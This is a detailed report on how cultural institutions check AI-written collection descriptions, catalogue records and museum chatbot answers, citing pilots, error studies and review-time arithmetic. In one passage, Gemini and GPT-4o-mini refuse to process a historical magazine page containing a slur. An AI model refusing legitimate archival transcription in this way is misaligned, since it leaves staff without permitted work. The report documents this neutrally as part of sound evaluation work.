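The guidelines date from 2022 and do not mention AI, so the gallery may hold its automatic texts to a different standard. If it does apply the guidelines, reviewers will have a lot to rewrite, and two minutes per draft will not be enough.

Publishing first also seems to conflict with the gallery's AI policy of June 2024. In April 2026, in slides for the Museum Publishing Digital Interest Group, the gallery's chief information officer, Rob Stein, said that the policy allowed "no unsupervised use" and that staff were advised to review all AI output before using it.

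The same slides show that Stein considered the rule open to debate. He set out a scale of five options, from no unsupervised AI at all to "Stop worrying so much and pursue scale quickly", and marked his own preference separately from the current policy. One intermediate option, using unsupervised AI with caveats and context, is close to what the gallery now does with its descriptions. The gallery may have changed the policy or made an exception. It may also count testing beforehand and review afterwards as supervision, in which case supervision no longer requires a person to read each text before the public does.

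### Volunteers and tags at the US National Archives

The National Archives' museum has two million tagged records, and one stated benefit of the system is that it frees staff for other work. Spending two minutes checking each record would undo that benefit, but tags are quicker to check than descriptions. At ten seconds a record, the whole set would take about 5,600 hours, which seven people could finish in six months. In ten seconds, a reviewer could notice that a letter about wheat prices has the tag "aviation", but couldn't read the letter.

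A bad tag in the museum will at worst give a visitor an irrelevant document. Errors matter more in the agency's pilots for writing catalogue metadata, because people will search and cite the results. One pilot is meant for billions of objects. Reviewing just one billion at two minutes each would take about 20,000 working years, so nobody will ever fully review that material.

Volunteers can do part of the work, and James reports that they already check some of the agency's AI metadata. At two minutes per record, a thousand volunteers each giving one hour a week could check two million records in about sixty-seven weeks. But volunteers tend to pick material that interests them, so a famous pension file may get several readers while a run of shipping invoices gets none. An agency that relies on volunteers still has to decide who will review the records they skip.

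Smaller museums can have students review AI output. MCN (2026), a museum-technology association, lists a conference session on the Mead Art Museum at Amherst College, where undergraduates edited and reviewed AI descriptions, supervised by museum and technology staff. The work also taught the students about AI, which gives a college good reason to pay for their time. College museums have a steady supply of students, which few archives can count on.

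### Editing after release in Norway

Norway's National Museum is running a pilot in which staff can edit AI descriptions through a purpose-built tool. The descriptions feed the collection's search engine, which uses embeddings to find works by meaning instead of by exact words. An error in a description can therefore hide the work from people searching for it. If a description calls a shepherd's lamb a dog, for example, a search for lambs is less likely to find the work. When someone edits a description, the system automatically makes a new embedding, which updates the search results.

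Nasjonalmuseet says staff "can review and edit" the descriptions, which is weaker than saying they must. It treats AI text as a starting point for further review and still lists quality control routines among its next steps. The approach suits a pilot with a limited dataset. For a whole collection, the museum would need to decide who reviews the descriptions and which ones they check.

The museum's sample prompt asks for a detailed description that a blind user can understand, including colours and composition, but does not tell the model to avoid interpretation, which the museum's principles rule out. Unless the full prompts are stricter, reviewers will have to remove by hand interpretation that one more sentence in the prompt might have prevented.

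### The case for publishing first, and the case against

Without unchecked descriptions, blind visitors have often had no descriptions at all. In April 2025 the National Gallery of Art's *Web Accessibility Statement* (2025) listed images without alt text among the known problems on older parts of the gallery's site. If one person had needed to check 140,000 drafts before release, the last would have gone online nearly three years later.

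Coverage matters as well as speed. Fakewhale points out that when a museum describes only its famous works, blind visitors get a narrower history of art than everyone else. Automatic descriptions cover prints, drawings and works by minor artists that no one would have described by hand for years.

The strongest argument against publishing these texts unreviewed is that the people who depend on them are the least able to check them. If a description mentions a dog where the painting shows a lamb, a sighted visitor can see the mistake, but a blind visitor has no reason to doubt it and may mention the dog to a friend. Fakewhale makes this argument well. The same problem weakens the usual safeguard of asking readers to report mistakes. Cleveland puts a link to a feedback form beside every description, but blind readers can't easily spot an invented object and sighted readers seldom need the description.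 A museum therefore can't take a low number of complaints as evidence that it has few errors.

Unchecked text also spreads quickly. FreshWater Cleveland's *Art meets AI* reports that the Cleveland museum has built its descriptions into a new interactive gallery and a new version of its mobile app. According to Infobae, the museum planned to release the new version of the app in November 2026. The museum should be able to correct its own copies fairly easily because each text stays with its image. It has no control over copies elsewhere, and a sentence pasted into a student's essay loses its AI notice.

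Blind and low-vision people can judge much about a description, including whether it is clear and has the details they want, but they need to work with a sighted reviewer to check its accuracy. *Images, Words, and Imagination* collected their feedback on captions for art and argues that this feedback should shape how researchers evaluate captioning models. The Norwegian museum is testing its alt text with visually impaired users.

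Publishing first is easier to justify for visual descriptions than for catalogue records. A description that sticks to what is visible is added where there was none, and historians are unlikely to cite it for a name or a date. A wrong creator or date in a catalogue record can end up in a footnote, and it may have replaced a record that was thin but correct. Even for visual descriptions, skipping the sample is hard to justify, because checking 300 drafts would delay publication by less than two days.

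## Who approves answers written for individual visitors and researchers?

Staff can hold back a catalogue description for two days while somebody checks a sample, but they often can't delay an answer to a question that long. When a researcher emails an archive, a member of staff still sends the reply and has time to check whatever an AI system drafted or looked up. When a visitor asks a museum's chatbot about a painting, the answer appears within seconds and nobody at the museum has read it. In that case, the museum can approve only what shapes the answer, such as the data the chatbot uses and the rules it follows.

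### When a member of staff sends the reply

The US National Archives is piloting a tool that finds relevant guidance for staff who handle requests for veterans' and personnel records. These staff work from an internal manual, the Case Reference Guide, which the agency describes as complex. The agency hopes the tool will speed up searches and shorten the training of new employees. FedScoop's *National Archives getting a big boost from AI* (2024) describes an early version that used Amazon's Kendra search service on a curated set of articles, policies and procedures.

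The tool answers questions from employees rather than from veterans. An employee might ask what proof a veteran's widow has to send, read the passage the tool returns, and then write to her. An employee who is unsure can check the manual. But new employees are the least likely to notice that a passage covers a different kind of case, and the tool is meant to shorten their training. The agency's inventory lists the pilot as still in progress and gives no figures for accuracy or time saved.

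NARA, as the agency is known, also lists a goal of using AI to group similar reference requests and send them to the right specialist. This is fairly safe, because a specialist who receives a misdirected question will usually see that it belongs elsewhere.

*NARA 2025 AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Shakir, 2025) summarises the agency's guidance for employees and contractors who use its approved AI assistant. The guidance requires "human review and validation for all AI-generated outputs", continuous evaluation of the tool, and a formal process for reporting incidents. These requirements matter for reference work because the agency has built Google's Gemini into staff email and documents, so an archivist can easily have it draft a reply.

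The same guidance forbids staff from giving the assistant sensitive data, including personal information. A request about a named veteran will usually contain personal information, so staff would have to remove it first or write the reply themselves. Shakir's summary does not define validation. For a reference reply, validation should at least include confirming that every cited record exists and supports the answer, especially as reference desks already receive requests for documents that chatbots have invented.

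Published accounts of archives or libraries that let AI draft replies to researchers are hard to find, though some staff may be doing it without announcing it. In *AI for Archival Research?*, McQuirter, a reference archivist at Hagley Library in Delaware, still directs researchers to the library's databases and reference staff. Valdosta State University Archives' *AI Assisted Workflows* asks staff to be ready to document which tool they used, what it did, how a person reviewed the result and what they changed. That would be a sensible record to keep with any AI-assisted reply.

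The closest research uses simulated questions. *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (2026) tested whether three language models treated library users fairly when answering made-up queries. Each model answered 2,500 queries for academic libraries and 2,500 for public libraries. The length of the replies gives some idea of how much work it would take to review them, though the study did not test their accuracy. Replies for public libraries averaged between 296 and 369 words, depending on the model. At 240 words a minute, a librarian would need more than a minute to read an average reply, before checking any of it.

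The National Archives' rule could not work for a public chatbot because no employee could validate each answer in time. According to 404 Media's *‘AI-Mazing Tech-Venture’*, the agency planned to launch one called Archie in December 2024, and employees had concerns. The agency's latest inventory, updated in February 2026, still lists a public chat interface as a future pilot.

### One question to the Australian Museum

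The Australian Museum in Sydney runs a service called Ask an Expert, where people upload a photograph with a short message and a staff member replies. If the staff member can't identify the animal, they send the question to the relevant team and pass the answer back. Wang, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational AI-Enhanced Exploration System to Query Large-Scale Digitised Collections*, report that a staff member at one of their workshops wanted the whole process automated, with answers coming straight from the collection.

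Their Collection Explorer is a step in that direction. It is a website with a map and a chatbot that covers nearly 1.7 million specimen records. The chatbot uses function calling, which means that programmers write a few fixed searches in advance, and the language model chooses one and fills in the blanks. Wang and colleagues follow one request, "Show me frogs near Castle Hill", through the system:

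1. The website sends the request to a server, which passes it to OpenAI's gpt-5-mini model with a list of the available searches.
2. The model decides that it needs collection data. It picks the specimen search and enters "frog" as the common name and "Castle Hill" as the place.
3. The server asks Google's geocoding service where Castle Hill is and receives the coordinates of a Sydney suburb.
4. The server searches the Atlas of Living Australia, the national biodiversity database through which the museum shares its records, and finds 23 specimens.
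5. The model receives the results and writes the answer. It gives the total, names three species and adds that most of the frogs date from between 1985 and 2005.
6. Software removes any technical remarks, repairs broken links and sends the answer to the visitor.

The museum's experts approved none of these sentences. They exercise control beforehand, through the records they put in the database and the searches the project team wrote.

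### Why an answer from real records can still be wrong

The team adopted fixed searches because an earlier prototype had been unreliable. In that prototype, the model wrote its own queries to a database of 59,295 bird records. When a query failed, the model answered from its general knowledge, sometimes wrongly. Twelve museum volunteers tried the prototype, asking about ten questions each, and unreliable answers came up in five of the interviews. With fixed searches, the model no longer writes queries, though it can still fill in a blank wrongly.

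Mistakes can enter at several steps. The final system searches every place that matches a name unless the visitor specifies a state, but in the example the geocoding service returned only the Castle Hill in Sydney, not the one in Queensland. A visitor asking about the Queensland one would have received an accurate list of frogs for the Sydney suburb instead.

The model's summary is another weak point. In the paper's sample code for a kangaroo search, the server requests ten records at a time, along with totals by year, but the paper's example of the data that reaches the model leaves out those totals. If the frog search worked the same way, the model received the total of 23 specimens but details for only ten, so its statement about when most of them were collected was partly a guess.

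In an example from Wang and colleagues, a visitor asks how many Christmas beetles the museum has from New South Wales, and the system returns what the paper calls a precise count of specimens from the family Scarabaeidae. Christmas beetles are only a small group in that family, which also includes dung beetles. If the count covers the whole family, it is too high, even if the software counted correctly. The answer links to the records so that visitors can verify it, but only a visitor who already knew something about beetles would notice the error.

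Some answers do not come from the records. If the model classifies a question as not needing collection data, it answers from general knowledge. It also uses its own image recognition to identify animals in visitors' photographs, which is the part of the system closest to Ask an Expert. In one example, it identifies crested pigeons in a garden and links to the museum's specimens of that species. If it named the wrong bird, it could still link to genuine specimens of that bird, which would make the mistake more convincing.

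Wang and colleagues did not measure how often the final system gives wrong answers, but they warn that it can still make errors when a question doesn't fit the available searches or a connection to another service fails.

### Answers that experts approve in advance

An institution can have people approve a chatbot's answers if the answers are written before anyone asks. Aydin, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Lighthouse*, describe a chatbot for the civil rights archives of the University of South Carolina. The first version covers the papers of John Henry McCray, a Black newspaper publisher and political organiser. One mode uses only a bank of stored questions, each with an answer and its sources. Software matches the user's question to one of these and returns the stored answer.

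Five people work on each answer to a question of judgement, more than American University uses for a catalogue record. Three history graduate students answer independently, a history scholar merges their answers, and another expert grades the result for accuracy, comprehensiveness and readability. Factual questions do not go through this process.

One of the questions is whether McCray needed to organise the Progressive Democratic Party, which he co-founded in 1944 to increase Black political participation. Asked for a short answer, one student wrote "Yes" and another wrote "Not necessary, but effective." The merged version called the party essential. The grader gave it 3 for accuracy and only 1 for comprehensiveness, because it was far too short to be useful. A longer version scored 5 and 4, but it also called the party necessary, so a reader would not know that the two students had disagreed.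 Aydin and colleagues recognise that historians expect several perspectives, but leave support for this to future work.

The other drawback is limited coverage. The McCray bank has ten topics with ten questions each, and Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that it does not help people explore the archive beyond questions the experts have already answered.

They therefore built a hybrid system, in which a language model drafts an answer and the system estimates the question's risk and the draft's reliability. The user gets the draft if the risk is low and the draft seems reliable; otherwise the system uses the approved bank. The risk estimate depends on a list of keywords from civil rights history, so a sensitive question in unexpected words could be rated low risk. The drafts come from a general-purpose model that the team had not trained on McCray's papers. The hybrid offers wider coverage,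 but some of its answers have no expert approval.

In the team's tests, the version that used only the approved bank scored highest on 50 factual questions. This is largely to be expected, since the team had built it from the same set of questions. The scores also measure how closely the wording matches a reference answer, so they are not error rates. The result shows that the bank can return what experts put into it, but not how well it handles new questions or unusual phrasing.

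Interactive Holocaust testimony, like the approved bank, uses answers prepared in advance. Survivors record them, and software plays the recording that best fits a visitor's question. The software never invents a survivor's words, but it can play the wrong recording, which turns a true statement into a misleading answer. By contrast, visitors to Ask Dalí, at the Dalí Museum in Florida, pick up a lobster-shaped telephone and hear an AI imitation of the painter's voice speak sentences he never said. It can respond to almost anything, but visitors can't tell from the voice which statements are based on anything Dalí said or wrote.

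### Ask Rosie, and rules for changing the subject

Crystal Bridges Museum of American Art in Arkansas launched Ask Rosie in June 2026, when it reopened after an expansion. A visitor photographs an artwork, and the web app identifies it, gives some basic information and invites questions. Shayne Hart, the museum's chief digital officer, told the New York publication Observer that the app matches the visitor's tone. Someone who asks an academic question gets a more academic answer, and the style can change during a conversation.

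Two visitors who ask about the same painting may therefore read quite different texts. Curators can approve the facts and the instructions, but there is no final wording for them to approve. In the abstract for a 2026 conference session, Treat, the museum's director of interpretation, and Boomstra, an outside adviser, say that curatorial staff helped to design the app. They list grounding its answers in old collections data as a challenge. A chatbot can repeat the errors in old records, just as AI descriptions can.

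Observer contrasts Ask Rosie with Artlas, a commercial app that can draw on information beyond what a museum supplies. If a visitor asks Artlas where to find the best ice cream in the city, the app passes the question to a general AI model. A museum could correct a wrong answer about a painting by correcting its own data, but it could not correct the general model's answer about ice cream that way.

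Some museum chatbots have rules for off-topic questions. According to Connecticut Public (2024), when visitors asked Ask Dalí for the winning lottery numbers, it declined in character and suggested that they talk about art. At the Cleveland Museum of Art, visitors try to trip up the ArtLens chatbot with questions about the World Series, and it steers them back to the painting. These rules keep conversations on the subject, but they don't help when a visitor asks a reasonable question that the museum's records can't answer, such as why a painter abandoned a canvas. The chatbot should then tell the visitor that the records don't contain the answer, but it may generate a plausible one instead.

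Human guides also answer without approval. The Museum of the Moving Image in New York employs more than 100 interns a year to talk to visitors in its exhibitions, and presumably nobody checks their answers either. But each intern talks to far fewer visitors than a chatbot does.

Neither Observer's article nor the conference abstract includes an error rate for Ask Rosie. Some of the favourable commentary comes from people close to the museum. Ontiveros Valdes (2026) notes in *AI can strengthen human connections to museums, report suggests* that Crystal Bridges organises Remuseum, the project whose report argues that AI can strengthen visitors' connections to art. She also cites a survey in which 43 per cent of US adults expected people to create all museum content, so a museum that wants visitors to trust its chatbot has good reason to publish the test results.

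### Testing before launch and reading the logs afterwards

Some of the Australian volunteers tested the bird prototype with questions they knew the answers to. A museum can do this systematically by having curators write several hundred questions and grade the replies. Experts can grade such answers fairly consistently. In *Talking to Data* (2025), five language models answered questions using passages from a humanities database, and experts rated the accuracy of the answers. The experts' agreement was 0.804 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

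Opening a chatbot to a few users first is another way to find problems while they affect fewer people. The British Government Digital Service tested GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions from official guidance, before starting to widen access (*Developing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026).

A chatbot can pass a good test and still make many mistakes if it answers enough questions. As with Cleveland's descriptions, finding no errors in a sample of 300 answers would still allow an error rate of about 1 per cent. Ask Dalí answered more than 30,000 questions in about its first seven months, so that rate would mean about 300 wrong answers. This also assumes that visitors ask the same kinds of questions as curators, which they probably don't.

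Conversation logs show what visitors ask. Ask Dalí received an average of more than 130 questions a day, so reading them all at one minute each would take over two hours a day. Reviewing a weekly random sample would be more practical, with extra attention to conversations in which the chatbot refused to answer or the visitor objected. The reviewer has to compare the answers with the records, because an error like the beetle count would look reasonable in a log.

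Answering visitors in several languages makes review more work. According to *How The Metropolitan Museum of Art Designed a Conversation* (2026), published by the system's supplier, Ask Mona, AI versions of four medieval statues at the museum have answered visitors in English, French, Spanish and Chinese since July 2026. A curator who reads only English could check only the English answers.

The Australian Museum has put the Collection Explorer online with a user survey, and the team planned to collect data for six months, including the range of questions people ask. The data should show where the fixed searches fall short, but a satisfaction survey is less likely to reveal wrong answers that visitors believed. When staff find an error in the logs, they can correct the record, change a search or add an approved answer for later visitors, but they usually can't reach the visitor who received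 the wrong answer.

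## What errors do reviewers find in AI drafts?

How long a reviewer takes to find and correct an error in a catalogue draft depends on what they have to consult. They can spot padding and guesswork by reading the draft alone. They have to compare the draft with the image to catch a misread inscription, and usually with the existing record to catch a wrong date. Recognizing missing context or a harmful term may require knowledge that is in neither the image nor the record.

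### One hundred silversmiths' tools

Cooper and Watkins's *Unlocking collections* clearly describes what reviewers changed at Te Papa, the New Zealand museum where they took two minutes per draft. Cooper, a history curator, and Watkins, who manages the museum's collections data, set up the pilot with a collection of silversmiths' and jewellers' tools, about 900 of which had photographs but no published description. They chose mass-produced tools because these seemed a better place to start than artworks or pictures of people.

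They used GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. Each request contained details from the museum's database and, where possible, two photographs. Cooper suggested the second photograph. When the model had only a view from above, it sometimes described handles that the tools did not have. The instructions asked for about 300 words, written for a person with a visual impairment, and ruled out speculation about what an object was for or why it mattered.

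Te Papa's *Gen AI collection descriptions*, published in January 2025, reports that reviewers edited every AI draft for the first 100 objects. In 80 per cent of cases the changes were minor, such as deleting unnecessary words or sentences. In the other 20 per cent, reviewers corrected a false statement or verified a detail, for instance by opening a high-resolution photograph to confirm an inscription. The museum does not count corrections and verifications separately, so reviewers found false statements in at most 20 of the 100 drafts.

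The review took about two minutes per description, or about three hours and 20 minutes in total, roughly thirteen times as long as the drafting. Reviewing all 900 tools would take 30 hours. Cooper still thought it was worthwhile, because she found it easier to delete a sentence than to write a whole description.

### Errors that show in the draft alone

Much of this editing removed padding. The model wrote that a worn pattern book "carries an aura of history through its physical condition". Reviewers cut the quoted phrase, which they could do without the photograph, and kept the names of two people associated with the book, Isaac and Frank Betteridge. The model wrote the phrase even though the museum's published instructions prohibited speculation about significance, so drafts still need checking when the prompt bans an error.

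The amount of padding varied with the type of object and the information supplied, and visually interesting objects tended to have fewer problems. The 300-word target may be partly responsible, since there is little to say about a plain punch. Watkins pointed out that words a person sees as padding may be keywords that search engines use. That justifies keeping a useful term or moving it to a subject field, but not keeping phrases such as "aura of history", which hardly anyone will search for.

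Speculation is harder to deal with because it may be true. In an example from *Polytropos*, a model wrote that a Japanese print of goldfish in a glass bottle "may suggest the influence of Western representational techniques". The word "may" shows a reviewer that this is a guess. A museum that describes only what is visible can delete the claim, but one that wants to keep it needs a specialist in Japanese prints to decide whether it is right.

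A draft can also read well but be unsuitable. In *Generative AI in Heritage Practice*, Witte, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could make Historic England's technical guidance easier to read. Historic England is the public body that advises on England's historic buildings and places. They compared ChatGPT with HAZEL, a chatbot they had trained on examples of good revisions. A copyeditor who knew the house style scored 25 AI-revised samples from 1 to 5.

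HAZEL averaged 4.07 for readability and accessibility but 3.57 for overall suitability, which was also ChatGPT's weakest score, at 3.62. These scores are a poor guide to current models because the study had only one copyeditor and no human revisions for comparison, and HAZEL's underlying model, GPT-3.5-turbo, is several generations old. Still, some guidance is so technical that simplifying it can remove part of its meaning, and an editor has to read the original to notice.

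### Errors that show against the image

The clearest factual error in Te Papa's AI drafts concerns a torn paper packet of copper sulphate. The visible part of its inscription reads "Scientific and Chem", but the model transcribed it as "Scientific and Clear", replacing what was probably the start of a longer word with a complete one. Staff had chosen a more detailed image setting to get richer descriptions, which also led the model to start transcribing inscriptions, sometimes incorrectly.

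The museum now takes the inscription from its database, where a person has verified it, and tells the model to always include it. This works only for objects whose inscriptions someone has transcribed.

In *Seeing History Unseen*, Mähr and Twente found errors in AI drafts that experts had ranked highly. They work on Stadt.Geschichte.Basel, a research project on the history of Basel whose online collection had more than 1,700 items and no alt text. They built a test set of 100 items, including photographs, maps, drawings, charts and newspaper pages, and used 20 in a survey. Four inexpensive models described each of the 20: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 8B. Twenty-one humanities scholars then ranked the four descriptions of each image from best to worst.

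GPT-4o mini came first most often, in 132 of the 420 rankings, and Gemini least often, in 86. The differences between the four models were not statistically significant (p = 0.11), but with only 20 images, the survey could have missed a real but modest difference. The best model varied from image to image, so a museum could not avoid errors just by choosing the model that came first most often.

The scholars' instructions were mainly about style and relevance, such as whether a text was concise and mentioned the most important features. Mähr and Twente therefore checked a selection of the top-ranked texts for accuracy themselves. In one, Gemini wrote that two people in a photograph on a 1992 leaflet were walking down a staircase, but they are walking up it. Fourteen of the 21 scholars had ranked this text first.

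Reviewers can also find some omissions by comparing the text with the image. The best-ranked text for a chart of attendance at a Basel stadium described the trend in football crowds, including the fall in 2020, but left out the trend in concert audiences and the number of matches. For four of the 20 survey images, the legend was in a separate file that the models did not receive, so some omissions from maps and charts may result from how the project stores its files.

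Reviewers cannot check every AI description against a photograph alone. *Polytropos* includes a Japanese bird-and-flower print whose writing a model described as "in gold". The writing looks yellow in the photograph, but a reviewer would need the museum's documentation to confirm that the material is gold.

### Errors that show against the record

Names, dates and places of origin most often need checking against the record. *Pothen* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models could supply them from a photograph alone. Nine models were given images of the same 750 museum objects that *Polytropos* drew on and asked to fill in five catalogue fields. Another model compared their answers with the curators' records. On a sample that people also judged, this model agreed with the human judges 88 per cent of the time.

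| Field | Lowest score among the nine models | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 22% | 37% |
| Culture | 44% | 65% |
| Period or date | 40% | 59% |
| Place of origin | 42% | 55% |
| Maker | 27% | 42% |
| All five correct | 2% | 8% |

The scores for makers are inflated because many of the objects have no known maker, and a model could get those right by answering "unknown". For the 423 objects with a named maker, GPT-4.1-mini was right 15.6 per cent of the time and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 13.5 per cent.

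Most of the errors that Jiang and colleagues analysed were consistent with the object's style. For example, GPT-4.1-mini placed a small butter dish in eighteenth-century France, and other models called it Japanese or Chinese, but an American firm, the Union Porcelain Works, made it in 1885. When a model named the maker correctly, it got at least one other field wrong 84 per cent of the time. One model correctly named the Union Porcelain Works as the maker of another piece but placed it in France or Germany. A reviewer who has confirmed the maker therefore still has to check the date and place.

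Museums can avoid many of these errors by giving the model the object's database record. When Te Papa supplied only the front view of a badge, the model described a metallic object "slightly larger than a standard playing card". With a second photograph and the database entry, it named the maker, Cimino Jewellers, and the approximate date, 1901. But because the model copied these details from the database, checking the draft against the database will catch copying mistakes but not a date that was already wrong there. Te Papa's reviewers did find inconsistencies in the museum's own data during the pilot, and staff have since corrected them.

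In the *Pothen* test, models gave a definite answer about 35 per cent of the time when the museum had left a field empty. Some of those answers could be right, but a reviewer has nothing in the record to check them against.

In *CHICO*, Oliveira and Costa (2026) assembled 60,397 records with usable images from Europeana. They found that the institutions' own descriptions were often missing, and that some contained information that nothing else in the record or image could confirm. They therefore do not treat those descriptions as the correct answer when testing AI descriptions. Reviewers should be equally careful about deleting a statement from an AI draft just because the old record does not mention it.

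### Errors that require outside knowledge

Invented references are a simple example of the errors in AI drafts. When Witte and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a bibliography on heritage preservation and wildlife, it produced false titles, journals and authors. An editor has no reason to suspect a plausible reference and can only check it by looking for the publication. Checking the 45 references in the appendix of one Historic England guide would take 45 minutes at a minute each.

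Subject headings also need to be checked against an outside source, because a sensible phrase may not be on the official list. *Assessing Large Language Models* (Chavez Moutran, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 14 pages of *Southern Architect and Building News*, a trade magazine published from 1882 to 1932. Six staff and student workers at the University of Texas at Austin scored the results from 1 (limited or inaccurate) to 4 (no errors), without knowing which model had produced each one.

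Transcriptions and summaries scored best. GPT-4o averaged 3.80 for transcribing page images, the highest score for any task. Among models that returned a result, average scores for subject headings ranged from 2.10 to 2.88, where 2 meant useful but with errors. These Texas scores combine accuracy with completeness and formatting, so they don't measure what share of the headings was wrong. American University's reviewers found similar problems with subject headings.

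A reviewer also needs outside knowledge to notice that a description leaves out the point of an image. Librarians at American University noticed such an omission because they recognised Nixon in a caricature. A model can also add a familiar explanation that does not fit the object. In *Polytropos*, a model described a set of Chinese stone panels as "executed in ink on stone". According to the account supplied to the researchers, the patterns are natural, and people selected and mounted the stone for them. The model's description sounds reasonable to anyone who does not know that such panels exist.

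*Polytropos* also tested whether AI descriptions preserve what is distinctive about an object. The researchers had an image generator draw 374 objects from the descriptions, then asked another model to name the culture each picture came from. Its answer matched the museum's record for 55 to 59 per cent of the drawings, depending on which model had written the description, but for only 52 per cent of the original photographs. The drawings looked slightly more typical of their cultures than the real objects did. This evidence is indirect, because the image generator may have added typical features itself. Still, it suggests that reviewers should ask whether a description could fit many similar objects, which is easier for those who have seen such objects.

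### Historical terms that are offensive now

One advertisement in the architecture magazine contained a racist slur, which the models handled differently. Gemini and GPT-4o-mini refused to process an image of the page. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced the slur with a neutral word when correcting the existing machine-read text. Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude Haiku repeated the slur in both the summary and the content warning. GPT-4o included it only in the transcript.

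Repeating a slur in a transcript can hurt readers, especially the people it insults. If a model replaces the slur, the transcript is no longer accurate, and a historian searching for racist language in advertisements will miss the page. A reviewer has to compare the transcript with the page to notice the replacement. If the model refuses to transcribe the page, there is no transcript, but staff can at least see that something is missing.

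GPT-4o's approach is the most sensible of these for an archive. It keeps the word in the text meant to reproduce the source and leaves it out of the archive's own summary. This approach will not suit every collection, and Chavez Moutran and colleagues recommend involving the communities concerned, who may know more than archivists about the harm a term can do.

Visual descriptions are harder because every word is the institution's own. Mähr and Twente discuss an antisemitic 1898 caricature about the nationalisation of Swiss railways. In the best-ranked description, Llama 4 Maverick wrote that Helvetia, the female figure representing Switzerland, kneels and asks a "rich Jew" for money. Mähr and Twente object that this repeats a stereotype as neutral description.

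The description begins by calling the picture an antisemitic caricature, so readers have some warning. If a reviewer removed every reference to the man being Jewish, a blind reader would not know what makes the picture antisemitic. A reviewer could instead write that the artist drew him as an antisemitic stereotype of a rich Jew, to make clear whose view it is. That takes more words, and the project's prompt allowed only 90 to 180 characters for most images. A reviewer who checked only whether the description matched the drawing would probably leave it unchanged.

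### Fewer errors, or less obvious ones?

*Are AI Models Getting Better at Cataloging?* (Han, 2026) is the most direct comparison over time. Han gave ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek and Gemini scanned pages from the same seven publications twice, eight months apart, using the same prompts. The second set of records was more accurate and complete, and the models now generally wrote "N/A" or something similar for missing information instead of inventing it. They still had trouble with subject headings and with links to authors' authority records.

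The newer models also sometimes filled in a book's physical description from a web search, although they had been given only page scans. A reviewer with the same scans could not tell whether the details were right or belonged to another edition. Han's short paper gives no error counts, and seven publications are too few to show how large the improvement was.

*Pothen* gives less evidence of progress. GPT-5.4-mini, released in 2026, got the period right for 50 per cent of objects, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini, released in 2025. Both got the place of origin right for about 51 per cent of objects and all five fields right for about 8 per cent. These are small models, and the most capable models of 2026 may do better. The results are still relevant to museums, which often choose small models for large collections because they are cheap.

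Errors have probably become fewer in transcription and in fields where a model can indicate that it has no information. There is little evidence of the same improvement in identifying objects from photographs. The remaining errors are also likely to be harder to see, partly because institutions can reject the worst models before review begins. Mähr and Twente excluded three cheaper models because they consistently produced empty or nonsensical text. Reviewers can reject such text without looking at the photograph, but they have to look at it to check details such as which way two people are walking on a staircase. Nobody seems to have measured this shift by counting each type of correction that reviewers make to older and newer models' descriptions of the same heritage objects.

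Te Papa has since tried using a second model to find errors. In the September 2026 post *Turning collections data checks into an AI conversation*, Watkins describes asking Microsoft Copilot for an infographic of how many items from each collection were on display. Copilot gave the right figures for birds, art and plants, but it also added figures for Performing Arts, Military History and Textiles, which are not valid collection names at the museum and did not appear in the report it was using. When Watkins had ChatGPT check the infographic, it quickly identified the unsupported names and numbers.

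That check was fairly easy because the source report contained the correct names and figures as text. To check the copper sulphate description, a second model would have to read the torn packet, and it could misread the same letters. Watkins warns that two models can agree and both be wrong. Human review remains a core requirement for AI output at Te Papa.

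## What errors get past reviewers, and why?

Te Papa's reviewers corrected false statements in at most 20 of 100 AI drafts, but that count doesn't measure how many errors they missed. If 20 corrected drafts were 90% of the faulty ones, reviewers missed about two others, but if they were only half, reviewers missed another 20.

### How to count what reviewers missed

The most direct way to measure how many errors reviewers catch is to plant some. Staff take drafts they know to be correct, change a date or an animal in some of them, and mix them into the ordinary queue. The share of planted errors that reviewers correct is the catch rate. If they correct 45 of 50, the catch rate is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 78 to 97. Staff need to keep a list of the planted errors so that they can remove any the reviewers miss before the drafts go online.

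Researchers already use planted errors to test AI reviewers of scientific papers. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) used 145. Some contradict another part of the paper, such as a speed-up of 2.25 times that becomes 2.5 times in the abstract. In nine, only the image in a figure contradicts the text. A museum would want plenty of errors like those nine in its own test, because a reviewer can't find them without looking at the picture.

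Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a language model wrote contradictions into papers. Human raters examined 50 of these contradictions and judged that 34 per cent did not fit the neighbouring sentences. The AI review systems did worse on real mistakes than on the planted ones. If human reviewers are similar, a catch rate measured on planted errors will overstate how many real errors they catch.

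A second method, which doesn't require planting errors, is to have two people review the same drafts without seeing each other's corrections. Suppose Anna finds 18 errors, Ben finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. Ben found 12 of Anna's 18, so his catch rate is about 67 per cent. If his 15 errors are 67 per cent of the total, there are about 22 or 23 errors. Together they found 21, so they probably both missed one or two. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everyone to spot, because neither list will contain them.

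Staff can also compare approved drafts with good existing records. The Library of Congress (2024) made this comparison for about 23,000 ebooks, but it used unreviewed AI output, so it measured the model's errors rather than reviewers' errors. To measure reviewers' errors, a library would hide the existing records, have reviewers correct the AI drafts, and then compare the corrected drafts with those records. This should work well for titles and authors, but poorly for subjects, on which cataloguers often disagree.

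### From a catch rate to a number of wrong records

If a share e of drafts contain an error and reviewers correct a share c of those, the share published with an error is e × (1 − c). For example, if 20 in 100 drafts contain an error and reviewers correct 90 per cent of those, two in 100 are published with an error. In a collection the size of Cleveland's, with 68,000 descriptions, that is 1,360 descriptions.

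| Faulty drafts that reviewers correct | Wrong records per 100 | Wrong records in 68,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.2 | 136 |
| 90% | 2 | 1,360 |
| 70% | 6 | 4,080 |
| 50% | 10 | 6,800 |
| 33% | 13.4 | 9,112 |

A better model may not reduce the number of published errors, because the errors it does make may be harder for reviewers to see. If a new model makes errors in 10 drafts out of 100 instead of 20, but reviewers catch 80 per cent of them instead of 90, two drafts in 100 are still published with errors.

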